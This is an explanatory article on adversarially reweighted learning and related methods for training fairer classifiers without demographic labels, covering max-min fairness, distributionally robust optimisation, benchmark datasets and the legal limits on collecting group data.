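# Adversarially reweighted learning: training fairer classifiers without group labels

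## The problem of unequal error when group labels are missing

Most techniques for making classifiers fairer need a record of each person's race or sex, at least during training. Banks, hospitals and employers often have no such record, and in some cases the law forbids them to ask for one. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) proposed adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which trains a classifier to do better for whichever demographic group it serves worst, without using group labels. During training, a second model raises the weight of examples in regions of the data where the classifier does badly, so the classifier has to adjust.

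### How an average can hide a small group

A classifier learns from examples, which are past cases with known outcomes. Each example has *features*, which are the facts the classifier may use (such as age, occupation or credit score), and a *class label*, which is the outcome it has to predict (such as whether a borrower repaid). A *group label* instead records which protected group a person belongs to, for example by race or sex.

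The *loss* on an example is a number that measures how wrong the classifier was. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. A classifier that gave the correct class a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11; at 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. *Ordinary training*, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss. In symbols, it minimises

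$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the prediction from the features of example $i$, $y_i$ is its class label, $\ell$ is the loss, and every *example weight* $w_i$ equals 1. A reweighting method keeps the formula and changes the weights.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one. The only feature is a credit score, and in both groups the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the large group, everyone who scored above 50 repaid and nobody else did. In the small group the dividing line was 30, perhaps because longer credit histories raise the score and these borrowers have short ones. The classifier isn't given group labels, so it has to use one cut-off for everybody. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

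The cut-off with the lowest average error is 50. It classifies all 900 members of the large group correctly but misjudges 20 of the 100 in the small group, who scored between 30 and 50 and repaid. The overall error rate of 2% hides a 20% error rate in the small group. The optimisation has still worked as intended, because lowering the cut-off by one point would correct one error in the small group and add nine in the large one.

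| Cut-off | Errors, large group | Errors, small group | Errors overall | False positive rate (large / small) | True positive rate (large / small) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 20% | 2% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 71% |
| 40 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% / 0% | 100% / 86% |
| 30 | 20% | 0% | 18% | 40% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

Here a positive prediction means "will repay". The false positive rate is the share of non-repayers whom the classifier approves, and the true positive rate is the share of repayers whom it approves.

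If every borrower in the small group has a weight of ten, lowering the cut-off by one point removes ten units of loss and adds nine, so the cut-off drops. With this crude loss it drops straight to 30, whereas with cross-entropy and a smooth model it would move gradually. Better features would also ease the conflict between the groups. If the lender knew borrowers' postcodes, and the small group lived mostly in a few of them, a classifier could learn a lower cut-off for those postcodes and hardly anyone would be worse off.

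Lahoti and colleagues adopt max-min fairness, a goal from the political philosophy of John Rawls, which means choosing the model under which the worst-off group does as well as possible. In the table that means a cut-off of 40, since any other leaves one of the groups with more than 10% errors. In this example, total errors rise fivefold as a result, from 20 people to 100. Max-min fairness permits gaps between groups. If some new feature let the large group fall to 1% errors while the small group stayed at 10%, the model would be no less fair by this standard. Lahoti and colleagues think this suits applications such as health care and face recognition, where it makes little sense to close a gap by serving the better-served group worse. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the Rawlsian name for a different goal from ARL's, minimising the variance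 of the groups' average outcomes, which a model that is equally bad for everybody would satisfy perfectly.

A parity constraint, by contrast, requires some rate to be equal or nearly equal across groups, and the choice of rate affects the cut-off. False positive rates are already equal at the cut-off of 50, where all the errors fall on the small group. Requiring equal true positive rates, called equality of opportunity, lowers the cut-off to 30. Requiring equal overall error rates puts it at 40, which is also the max-min answer here. A lender who ignored the scores and tossed a coin for each applicant would, on average, meet all three requirements.

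Lahoti and colleagues measure success by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. They chose it because a model cannot do well on it just by predicting the more common class, and because it does not depend on a cut-off. They compute AUC separately for each protected group and report the lowest value, AUC(min), and the value for the smallest group, AUC(minority).

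Because AUC does not depend on a cut-off, it can miss errors like those in the lending example. Within each group, everyone who repaid had a higher score than everyone who did not, so both groups have an AUC of exactly 1. A lender who watched only AUC(min) would see a flawless model, even though one small-group borrower in five got the wrong decision. AUC(min) can reveal that a model ranks members of a group in the wrong order, but not that the cut-off is wrong for them, so a gain in AUC is not necessarily a gain in fairness.

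### Why group labels are often missing

Group labels are sometimes missing because nobody asked for them. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, give the example of a service that never requested its users' gender, and note that many image collections have no demographic information. Where an organisation does ask, people may decline. A credit card company can require the facts it needs to assess risk, but its demographic questions are often optional, so only a few applicants answer them. Wang and colleagues mention people who omit their gender from health surveys, for privacy or because it seems irrelevant, and job applicants who withhold it in fields dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination. Recorded labels can also be wrong, because people misreported them or because someone filled the gaps with another classifier's predictions.

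A classifier can still use group membership when the group label is left out. Kenfack and colleagues give the standard example of postcodes. People of the same origin tend to live in the same neighbourhoods, so a model without access to race can still rely on it indirectly. An organisation that keeps no group labels therefore still has the problem of unequal error, and it has fewer ways to detect it.

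Group labels can also be missing for legal reasons. Lahoti and colleagues cite a US credit rule, 12 CFR 1002.5, which is part of Regulation B and implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. At the end of August 2026, the rule still prohibited creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction, with certain exceptions. The official text is in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the rule.

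The exceptions are wider than summaries of the rule usually suggest. Creditors must request such information for loans secured on the applicant's home, so that regulators can monitor them, and a similar duty covers certain lending to small businesses. A creditor may also ask in order to "self-test" its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. A US mortgage lender may therefore well have group labels, while a credit card issuer usually will not. The section also covers only the collection of this information. Section 1002.6 covers its use, a distinction that Lahoti and colleagues do not make when they describe the rule as a ban on using the information.

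They describe creditors as caught between demands to lend fairly and not to look at group labels. The CFPB has since relaxed the demand for fairness. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's note, reports that a final rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test" from the regulation. That test held creditors responsible for disparate impact, where a practice that seems neutral harms a protected group more than others. A classifier that misjudges one group far more often, without ever having seen a group label, is close to a textbook case of disparate impact.

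The change may not last, because two lawsuits challenge it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), describes a suit in the federal court for the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced another, which two civil-rights and community-development groups filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, so it is not a neutral source. For now, US creditors outside the exceptions still may not ask applicants for group labels, and under Regulation B they have less reason to worry about what those labels would have shown.

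In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets what Lahoti and colleagues call "heightened prerequisites" for using racial information. This is more accurate than the statement by Kenfack and colleagues that the GDPR prevents its use. Article 9(1) sets stricter rules for special categories of personal data, which are listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated copy of a newer provision. The categories are race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex is not on the list, so a European company faces lower legal hurdles when checking its model for unequal treatment of women than when checking for unequal treatment of an ethnic minority.

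Proposed amendments to the GDPR had not passed by late October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that three-way talks with the European Parliament and the Commission were still to come.

The EU's AI Act has changed more. Its Article 10(5) used to let providers of "high-risk" AI systems process special categories of data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

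Article 4a extends the old permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The processing must still be strictly necessary, and is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must secure the data, may not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not sooner. The article does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says it will start on 2 December 2027 for many of those systems, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026.

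If a method like ARL corrected bias well enough without group labels, the necessity condition would make it harder for a company to argue that it needed sensitive data for the correction. But the company would still need the data to find out whether the method had worked. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that ARL's effectiveness is hard to evaluate in a real application without demographic data. In their experiments, they trained and tuned the models without group labels, then used the labels to compute the AUC for each group, which an organisation without group labels cannot do.

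### What developers do instead

The two surveys describe several ways to handle missing group labels. One is to use a proxy, either a feature that correlates with the group or the output of a model that predicts it. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy will lead the developer to over- or underestimate the bias, and Kenfack and colleagues warn that wrong guesses about people's demographics can do more harm than having none. When some people have disclosed their group, a developer can use semi-supervised techniques to extend the information in those labels to everyone else. Group labels can also be kept encrypted or held by a trusted third party, but someone must still collect them. Worst-case training uses no group labels and tries to improve performance on whatever part of the data the model serves worst. ARL takes this approach, as does its closest forerunner, the distributionally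 robust optimisation (DRO) of Hashimoto and colleagues.

### The three datasets

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three public datasets widely used in fairness research. In each, they considered four intersecting groups: White men, White women, Black men and Black women. The sizes below are the ones they reported. The shares are approximate and describe the public files, in which people of other races make up the remainder.

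| Dataset | Prediction task | Examples | White / Black | Male / Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Is the person's income above $50,000? | 40,701 | 86% / 10% | 67% / 33% |
| LSAC | Will the law student pass the bar exam? | 27,479 | 84% / 6% | 56% / 44% |
| COMPAS | Will the defendant be re-arrested within two years? | 7,215 | 34% / 51% | 81% / 19% |

Adult comes from a 1994 US census survey. LSAC is named after the Law School Admission Council, which followed students who entered US law schools in 1991. The task is to predict bar exam results, although papers often describe LSAC as a dataset about admissions. COMPAS is named after a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica assembled the data in 2016 from records in Broward County, Florida, to investigate the tool.

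In COMPAS, unlike the other two datasets, Black people are the majority and White women are the smallest of the four groups. The 6,172 records that ProPublica analysed include 482 White women and 549 Black women. Yet the AUC(minority) that Lahoti and colleagues report for COMPAS matches their figure for Black women, so the column does not describe the smallest group on this dataset.

The Adult dataset has been heavily criticized. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a larger version from the original census sources and argued that researchers should move to newer data. Their main criticism is of the $50,000 income threshold. About 24% of the people in Adult earn more than that, but only about 12% of the Black people and 11% of the women do. A model that predicted "under $50,000" for every woman would be right 89% of the time, so accuracy for women can be high even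 if the model has learned nothing about them. Ding and colleagues also found that changing the threshold changed both the amount of unfairness they measured and the apparent benefit of the remedies. Results on Adult therefore depend partly on an arbitrary threshold applied to 1994 incomes.

AUC does not reward a classifier for answering "no" for everyone, but it is unsteady when a group has few positive examples. Lahoti and colleagues held back 30% of each dataset for testing. In Adult, roughly one Black woman in seventeen earns above the threshold, so the test data include only a few dozen such women, and the AUC for Black women depends on how the model ranks them against other Black women. Over ten runs of ordinary training, that AUC had a standard deviation of 0.024, compared with 0.0005 for White people.

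The class labels in COMPAS are unreliable because they record arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on what a person did. Lahoti and colleagues call the labels noisy and suspect that this is partly why ARL brought little benefit on this dataset. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had required two full years of observation for people who were not re-arrested, but not for those who were, and so kept too many of the latter. The dataset's two-year re-arrest rate is 45%, but it would be about 36% if the same rule applied to everyone. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adds that good results on such data are little evidence of justice in a courtroom, because papers tend to treat the dataset as a generic test and ignore how courts use risk scores. Of these problems, the wrong labels matter most for ARL, because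 it gives more weight to examples the classifier gets wrong, and so also to examples whose recorded outcome is false.

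## Protecting the worst-off group when the groups are unknown

### Max-min fairness as a game between known groups

If every example had a group label, the max-min goal would be easy to write down. Lahoti and colleagues first state it in terms of a utility such as AUC. But AUC does not change smoothly as the model changes, so gradient-based training cannot use it directly. They therefore switch to a loss and look for the model $h$ that solves

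$$\min_{h}\ \max_{s}\ L_s(h)$$

where $L_s(h)$ is the average loss of group $s$. The two goals can come apart, since the model with the lowest worst-group loss need not have the highest AUC(min).

Another way to write the problem is as a game. One player chooses the model, and the other gives each group a weight $\lambda_s$. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1:

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{s}\lambda_s L_s(h)$$

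The sum is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Both formulas therefore have the same solution. The game is more useful in practice because the weights can change gradually during training.

In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) worked out this game for federated learning, where a central model learns from data that stay on many phones or other devices. The phones that supply most of the data may not resemble those on which the model will run, so the researchers train the model for the worst possible mixture of sources. In each round, the algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly to lower the weighted loss, raises each source's weight by an amount proportional to that source's current loss, and then adjusts the weights so that they add up to 1 again. For convex losses, which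 have no misleading local minima, they prove that the expected gap between the model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. The proof does not cover neural networks.

They also give an example of how far ordinary training can be from the max-min solution. Two groups of equal size have identical features. Every label is 1 in the first group, while the labels in the second are split evenly between 0 and 1. Ordinary training gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, for a loss of 0.29 in the first group and 0.84 in the second. The max-min solution gives it a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 in both. This lowers the worst-off group's loss by 0.14 but raises the other group's by 0.41, and the resulting model is useless because it gives both classes the same probability. Max-min fairness can thus greatly increase the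 loss in other groups when one group's outcomes are hard to predict and its members cannot be identified from the features.

The loss of accuracy was smaller on the Adult data, where the two groups were 413 people with a doctorate and 32,148 without. Ordinary training classified 69.6% of the doctorate holders correctly and 82.2% of the others. The game changed these figures to 71.5% and 80.2%. Because the groups differ so much in size, the model misclassified about 80 more people without a doctorate for each additional doctorate holder it classified correctly.

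Mohri and colleagues call their goal "good-intent fairness" because it addresses only bias that comes from the training procedure. If employers have consistently underpaid women, a model that predicts salaries will learn to predict lower salaries for women, and reweighting the groups will not change that.

### What the goal borrows from Rawls

Rawls's difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society", in the wording of the reference entry *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*. As Buijsman (2023) points out in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, the principle concerns absolute levels of welfare rather than differences between groups, as does max-min fairness. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) treat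 accuracy as a resource to distribute and also borrow Rawls's argument about stability, that minorities will support an arrangement that does the best it can for the worst-off.

Adversarially reweighted learning leaves out much of Rawls's theory. Rawls wrote about the basic structure of society, such as its constitution and economic system, and about "primary goods" such as rights, liberties, income and wealth. Accuracy is not one of these goods, and it does not always benefit the person being classified. For example, a loan applicant may be glad to be wrongly approved. A high loss also doesn't make a group disadvantaged in Rawls's sense, since the worst-off group in the Adult experiment consisted of people with doctorates.

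Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that Rawls put equal basic liberties and fair access to positions ahead of the difference principle. Rigobon also notes that max-min fairness is Rawlsian only between groups. Within each group it minimises the average loss, so it would allow a serious harm to one member if enough others benefited slightly, as a utilitarian would.

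Philosophers disagree about whether Rawls's theory can be applied to machine learning models. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that principles for the basic structure of society were not meant to govern individual actions, and leaves open whether they can ever justify a fairness metric. Buijsman replies that the principles' wider scope "shouldn't prevent us from applying them at a smaller scale". *Measuring the right thing* (2025) also accepts this extension, but criticises Buijsman for defending the choice of Rawls only by citing Rawls's influence. Even if the extension is legitimate, someone still has to show that a lower loss improves people's lives in the particular application. That is plausible for a speech recogniser or a diagnostic tool, but less so for a classifier that predicts re-arrest.

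### Protecting every group above a minimum size

The game requires group labels because each group's weight is supposed to rise with its average loss, which can't be computed without knowing who is in the group. Giving every example its own weight does not solve the problem, because all the weight would end up on the example with the highest loss. Rigobon studies this extreme and considers it closer to Rawls than the group version, but it lets one odd record dominate the model's training.

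Hashimoto and colleagues limit the weights by assuming that every group that needs protection makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. To train only on a group of exactly that size, a developer would multiply its members' weights by $1/\alpha$, or 5 if $\alpha$ is 0.2, and everyone else's by 0. The simplest way to cover all such groups is to take the worst case over every set of weights that average 1 and never exceed $1/\alpha$. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this worst case is the average loss of the share $\alpha$ of the population with the highest losses, so no group of that size or larger can have a higher average loss.

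Hashimoto and colleagues use a slightly different limit, which they found easy to optimise and more effective in their tests. They measure the distance between the original population $P$ and a reweighted one $Q$ by the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average squared difference between the new weights and 1. Their method, DRO, minimises the worst average loss over all populations within a certain distance:

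$$R_{\mathrm{dro}}(h)=\max_{Q:\ D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell],\qquad r=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2$$

Focusing on a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population gives no one a weight above $1/\alpha$, so for any minority the squared difference between a weight and 1 is at most $r$. Every protected group is therefore one of the populations $Q$ that the maximum covers, and its average loss cannot exceed $R_{\mathrm{dro}}$. Lowering $R_{\mathrm{dro}}$ lowers this upper bound for every such group, even if no one knows the group exists.

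A search over all possible reweightings sounds impractical, but a theorem that Hashimoto and colleagues take from Duchi and Namkoong reduces it to a search for one number, $\eta$. This is the *dual form*:

$$R_{\mathrm{dro}}(h)=\min_{\eta}\ \left\{C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}+\eta\right\},\qquad C=\sqrt{2\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2+1}$$

The subscript + means that a negative difference counts as 0. For $\alpha=0.2$, $1/\alpha-1$ is 4, so $C$ is $\sqrt{33}$, or about 5.7.

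An example with a loss below $\eta$ contributes nothing to the average, so training ignores it. Above $\eta$, an example's weight is proportional to how far its loss exceeds $\eta$. In one experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.95, which is the loss when a classifier gives the correct class a probability of about 0.39. Training therefore ignored every example where the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability than that. An example where that probability was 0.1 had about five times the weight of one where it was 0.3.

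The constant $C$ is larger than necessary. Duchi and Namkoong define the divergence with a factor of ½, which Hashimoto and colleagues omit without adjusting their formula for $C$. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula without the 2, which gives 4.1 for $\alpha=0.2$. An even smaller constant would be enough. Weights that average 1 and never exceed $1/\alpha$ have an average square of at most $1/\alpha$, so the divergence is at most $1/\alpha-1$. For $\alpha=0.2$, this bound is 4, compared with 16 for $r$, and the matching constant is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2.

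The guarantee still holds with a larger constant, but the method then protects smaller groups than the developer asked for. A $C$ of 5.7 covers every group that makes up at least 3% of the population. The table shows the effect when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Method | $C$ | Threshold $\eta$ | Share of examples that count | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
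| Hashimoto and colleagues | 5.7 | 0.96 | 4% | 0.99 |
| Zhai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0.92 | 8% | 0.97 |
| Smallest sufficient constant | 2.2 | 0.73 | 27% | 0.91 |
| Average of the worst 20% | – | 0.80 | 20% | 0.90 |

A developer who wants to protect groups that make up 20% of the data, and who uses the original constant, would train on only 4% of the data at any one time. Developers can avoid the formula by tuning $\eta$ instead, as Hashimoto and colleagues suggest.

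In simple cases, this kind of training finds the max-min solution without group labels. Duchi and Namkoong consider several groups whose members scatter around different centres, and a model that must predict one point for everyone. When $\alpha$ is 1, minimising the average loss of the worst-served share $\alpha$ gives the overall mean, which large groups dominate. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the solution moves to the point that minimises the greatest distance to any group's centre. Real data are rarely this simple, and a very small $\alpha$ can make training collapse into a useless model.

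The developer also needs a value for $\alpha$. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a survey technique called randomised response. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. No single answer reveals anyone's sex with certainty, but if a share $\beta$ of all answers is "female", the share of women is about $2\beta-\tfrac12$. For example, if 35% of answers are "female", about 20% of participants are women. This works only for groups that somebody thought to ask about, and a US credit card issuer might not be allowed to ask even in this form.

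### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly concerned with services that retrain on their own users' data. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them will stop using it. The next version then learns from fewer of their recordings and works worse still for those who remain. In their model of this process, the expected number of users in group $k$ changes from one round to the next by

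$$N_k^{(t+1)}=N_k^{(t)}\,\nu(L_k)+b_k$$

where $\nu(L_k)$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

Ordinary training can make such a service unfair even if it starts out balanced. In one of their examples, half the users have a true value of −1 and half have +1, and the service predicts one number for everybody. With squared error as the loss, ordinary training predicts the average, 0, which is equally bad for both groups. But if a share $e^{-L}$ of each group stays, where $L$ is the group's loss, the balance is unstable. A slight surplus of one group pulls the prediction towards that group, so more of its members stay, and the surplus grows by about 10% a round.

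They then simulated a classification task with two groups that started out the same size. One classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Under ordinary training, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With DRO, accuracy held at about 80%. Even a group that made up 1% of the data had an accuracy of 75%, although they had set $\alpha$ to 0.2, perhaps partly because the constant is generous.

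In a further experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets, of which between 10% and 90% were in African-American English and the rest in Standard American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each retyped ten tweets with the help of one of the predictors, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers fed 1,000 of these responses into their retention model to simulate repeated retraining. In the simulation, DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who stayed from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse figures for Standard American English.

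This is reasonable evidence that DRO can make a product better for speakers of a minority dialect. It is weaker evidence about who would stop using it, since no one left and the workers were typing other people's tweets. The workers' comments suggest they cared more about help with slang than with common words, so part of the benefit may be specific to autocomplete.

### Groups that nobody would recognise

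The guarantee covers every set of people above the minimum size, including sets whose members have nothing in common except that the model does badly on them. Critics can fairly object that such a set is not a group in any sense that matters for fairness, and that protecting it may divert effort from a real group that needs it.

The lending example from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose each error counts as a loss of 1, and the lender minimises the average loss of the worst-served tenth of borrowers, because the small group makes up a tenth of the total. At the cut-off of 50, the worst-served tenth consists of the 20 misjudged borrowers and any 80 others, so its average loss is 20%. At the max-min cut-off of 40, the lender misjudges 100 borrowers, 90 of them in the large group. Those 100 are the worst-served tenth, with an average loss of 100%. The lender would therefore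 stay at 50, and the small group would gain nothing.

The ceiling is still valid at 40, but it gives no guidance there because it says only that no group of 100 or more has an error rate above 100%, which is always true. With this loss, the individual losses show only the total number of errors, so no method could select 40 over 50 using them alone. Cross-entropy also depends on how confident the classifier was in each error, which helps if the classifier is more confidently wrong about the small group.

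Hashimoto and colleagues expect the ceiling to be tight when members of a group all have similar losses, and loose when a group that does well on average contains a badly served minority of size $\alpha$. They call DRO unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the "implied minorities" may not match groups that have suffered historical bias. Lahoti and colleagues nevertheless compare it with ARL on such tasks, including predicting re-arrest.

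The usual defence is that a guarantee for every group requires this. A developer who lists the groups in advance may leave out speakers of a dialect, or protect women and Black people separately while Black women do badly. DRO needs no list, which is a good reason to use it when nobody knows which groups are at risk, as in speech recognition. The defence is less persuasive when the worry is specifically about race or sex, because a low upper bound on loss for every conceivable group may be unattainable, and the lending example shows that the model with the lowest bound need not be the best one for the group of concern. High losses can also come from wrong labels, which Zhai and colleagues found to destabilise DRO, though *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) disputes that their remedy is reliable.

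One response is to protect fewer groups. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) considers only groups that differ in their mix of features, so people with the same features can no longer be put in different groups just because the model was right about some and wrong about others. ARL instead concentrates on groups that a second model can identify from the features and the class label.

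## Groups that can be recognised from features and labels

Adversarially reweighted learning narrows the worst case to sets of examples that a fairly simple function can pick out. Lahoti and colleagues start with a family $\mathcal{F}$ of functions, each of which takes an example's features $x$ and class label $y$ and returns either 1 or 0. A group $S$ is *computationally identifiable* if the family contains a function $f$ that returns 1 for the group's members and 0 for everyone else:

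$$f(x,y)=1\quad\text{if and only if}\quad (x,y)\in S$$

The lending example contains such a group. At the cut-off of 50, the lender misjudges 20 borrowers from the small group who scored between 30 and 50 and repaid. No one in the large group who scored in that range repaid. A function that returns 1 for borrowers who scored between 30 and 50 and repaid therefore picks out exactly those 20 people, even though the lender has no record of anyone's group.

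The number of groups the definition covers depends on the family $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible function, any set of people whose records differ from everyone else's is identifiable, and the method has to protect the same arbitrary sets as DRO. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only very simple functions, it may not be able to identify the group that needs protection.

The words "if and only if" make the definition stricter than ARL needs. Two clerks may have the same age, job, education and income but different races, and no function of those facts can place one in a group and leave the other out. Hardly any protected group in real data would meet the definition. In practice, Lahoti and colleagues rely on a correlation between group membership and regions of the data. The group makes up a larger share of some regions than of others, so extra weight on those regions benefits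 it more than most groups.

### Multicalibration and subgroup fairness

Lahoti and colleagues take the idea from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, in which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) studied predictors that neglect part of a population. A predictor is calibrated for a community if, among the members it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% repay, and likewise for every other percentage. A lender could achieve this by giving every member the community's average repayment rate, but if that rate is low, the lender turns away all the members who would have repaid. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within every set in a large collection, each of which a simple function can pick out from people's data. The function might be a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, and it need not involve race or sex.

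A predictor would have to be perfect to be accurate for every possible set of people. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find people who did better than predicted, and it may be unclear whether the developer overlooked their promise or they were lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore hold the developer responsible only for sets that an efficient computation could have found in the data.

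In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use a similar restriction for parity constraints. They imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that approves only Black men and White women. It approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women. Their remedy, *subgroup fairness*, requires near-parity across every subgroup that a chosen family of functions can define from the protected attributes. An auditing algorithm searches for the subgroup with the worst violation and the classifier adjusts, much as in ARL. They prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, even for linear functions, although standard training methods often work in practice.

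The problem also occurs outside toy examples. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on four datasets and found that equalising false positive rates for each protected attribute separately often left subgroups with very different rates. Their measure multiplies a subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so a large gap for a tiny group counts for little. In *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias*, Kobayashi and Nakao (2020) object that this weighting leads developers to ignore discrimination against minorities.

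Lahoti and colleagues say that ARL differs from this earlier work because it doesn't use protected features as inputs and because it tries to improve results for the worst-off group rather than reduce gaps between groups. This is a fair contrast with Kearns and colleagues. It fits Hébert-Johnson and colleagues less well, because their functions need not use protected features and multicalibration requires accurate predictions within each set, not equality between sets.

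A bigger difference is that ARL's functions for defining groups use the class label, which is the outcome, as well as facts about the person, whereas those in both earlier approaches use only the facts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use an example to explain why they leave out the outcome. A forecast made a year ahead gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that A's sunny days were just as sunny as B's but had a much gloomier forecast. The complaint is unreasonable, because nobody could have known a year earlier which days would be sunny.

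Under ARL's definition, though, "in city A, and dry" is an identifiable group. The cross-entropy loss is 1.61 on A's dry days and 0.22 on its wet days. A forecaster who wanted to minimise the larger of the two losses would predict a 50% chance of rain, which is not how often it rains in A.

Kearns and colleagues also point out that nobody can reasonably promise to protect the people whom the classifier gets wrong, since every imperfect classifier is unfair to them. Yet anyone with the classifier and the class labels can work out who they are, so a rich enough family makes this group identifiable too. ARL avoids this only to the extent that the adversary is simple. If the classifier is linear, a linear function of the features and class label can pick out the positives with low scores or the negatives with high scores, but not both at once. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lahoti and colleagues' paper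 made the related point that unless the adversary learns smooth functions, nothing guarantees that it will find coherent regions instead of outliers.

### Why the class label has to be an input

Lahoti and colleagues illustrate their approach with a scatter plot of orange and green points. The classifier is given each point's position but not its colour, which represents the protected group. The positive and negative points separate well within each colour, but a classifier trained in the ordinary way on all the points makes more errors on the green ones. These errors cluster at the bottom of the plot, among points with a positive class label, so it is easy to see where the classifier fails without knowing any colours. Errors due to wrong labels would be scattered across the plot.

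A function of position alone could not separate the positive points at the bottom of the plot from the negative points there. Lahoti and colleagues call access to the class label "crucial" because without it the adversary must give a group's positive and negative examples the same weight, which works badly when positives are much rarer in one group than in another.

Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2020) make a more general argument in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*. Suppose nothing restricts the classifier, so that it can give a separate prediction for every combination of features. Let $p$ be the share of positives among people with features $x$, and let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be the weights of the positive and negative examples among them. With cross-entropy, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is

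$$h(x)=\frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p+w_0\,(1-p)}$$

If the weights depend only on the features, $w_1$ equals $w_0$ and they cancel, so the best prediction is $p$, the same as in ordinary training. In the lending example, 200 people scored between 30 and 50 and 20 of them repaid, so $p$ is 10%. Multiplying all 200 weights by ten leaves the prediction at 10%. Giving a weight of ten to those who repaid and one to those who did not raises it to 53%, and the lender approves all 200.

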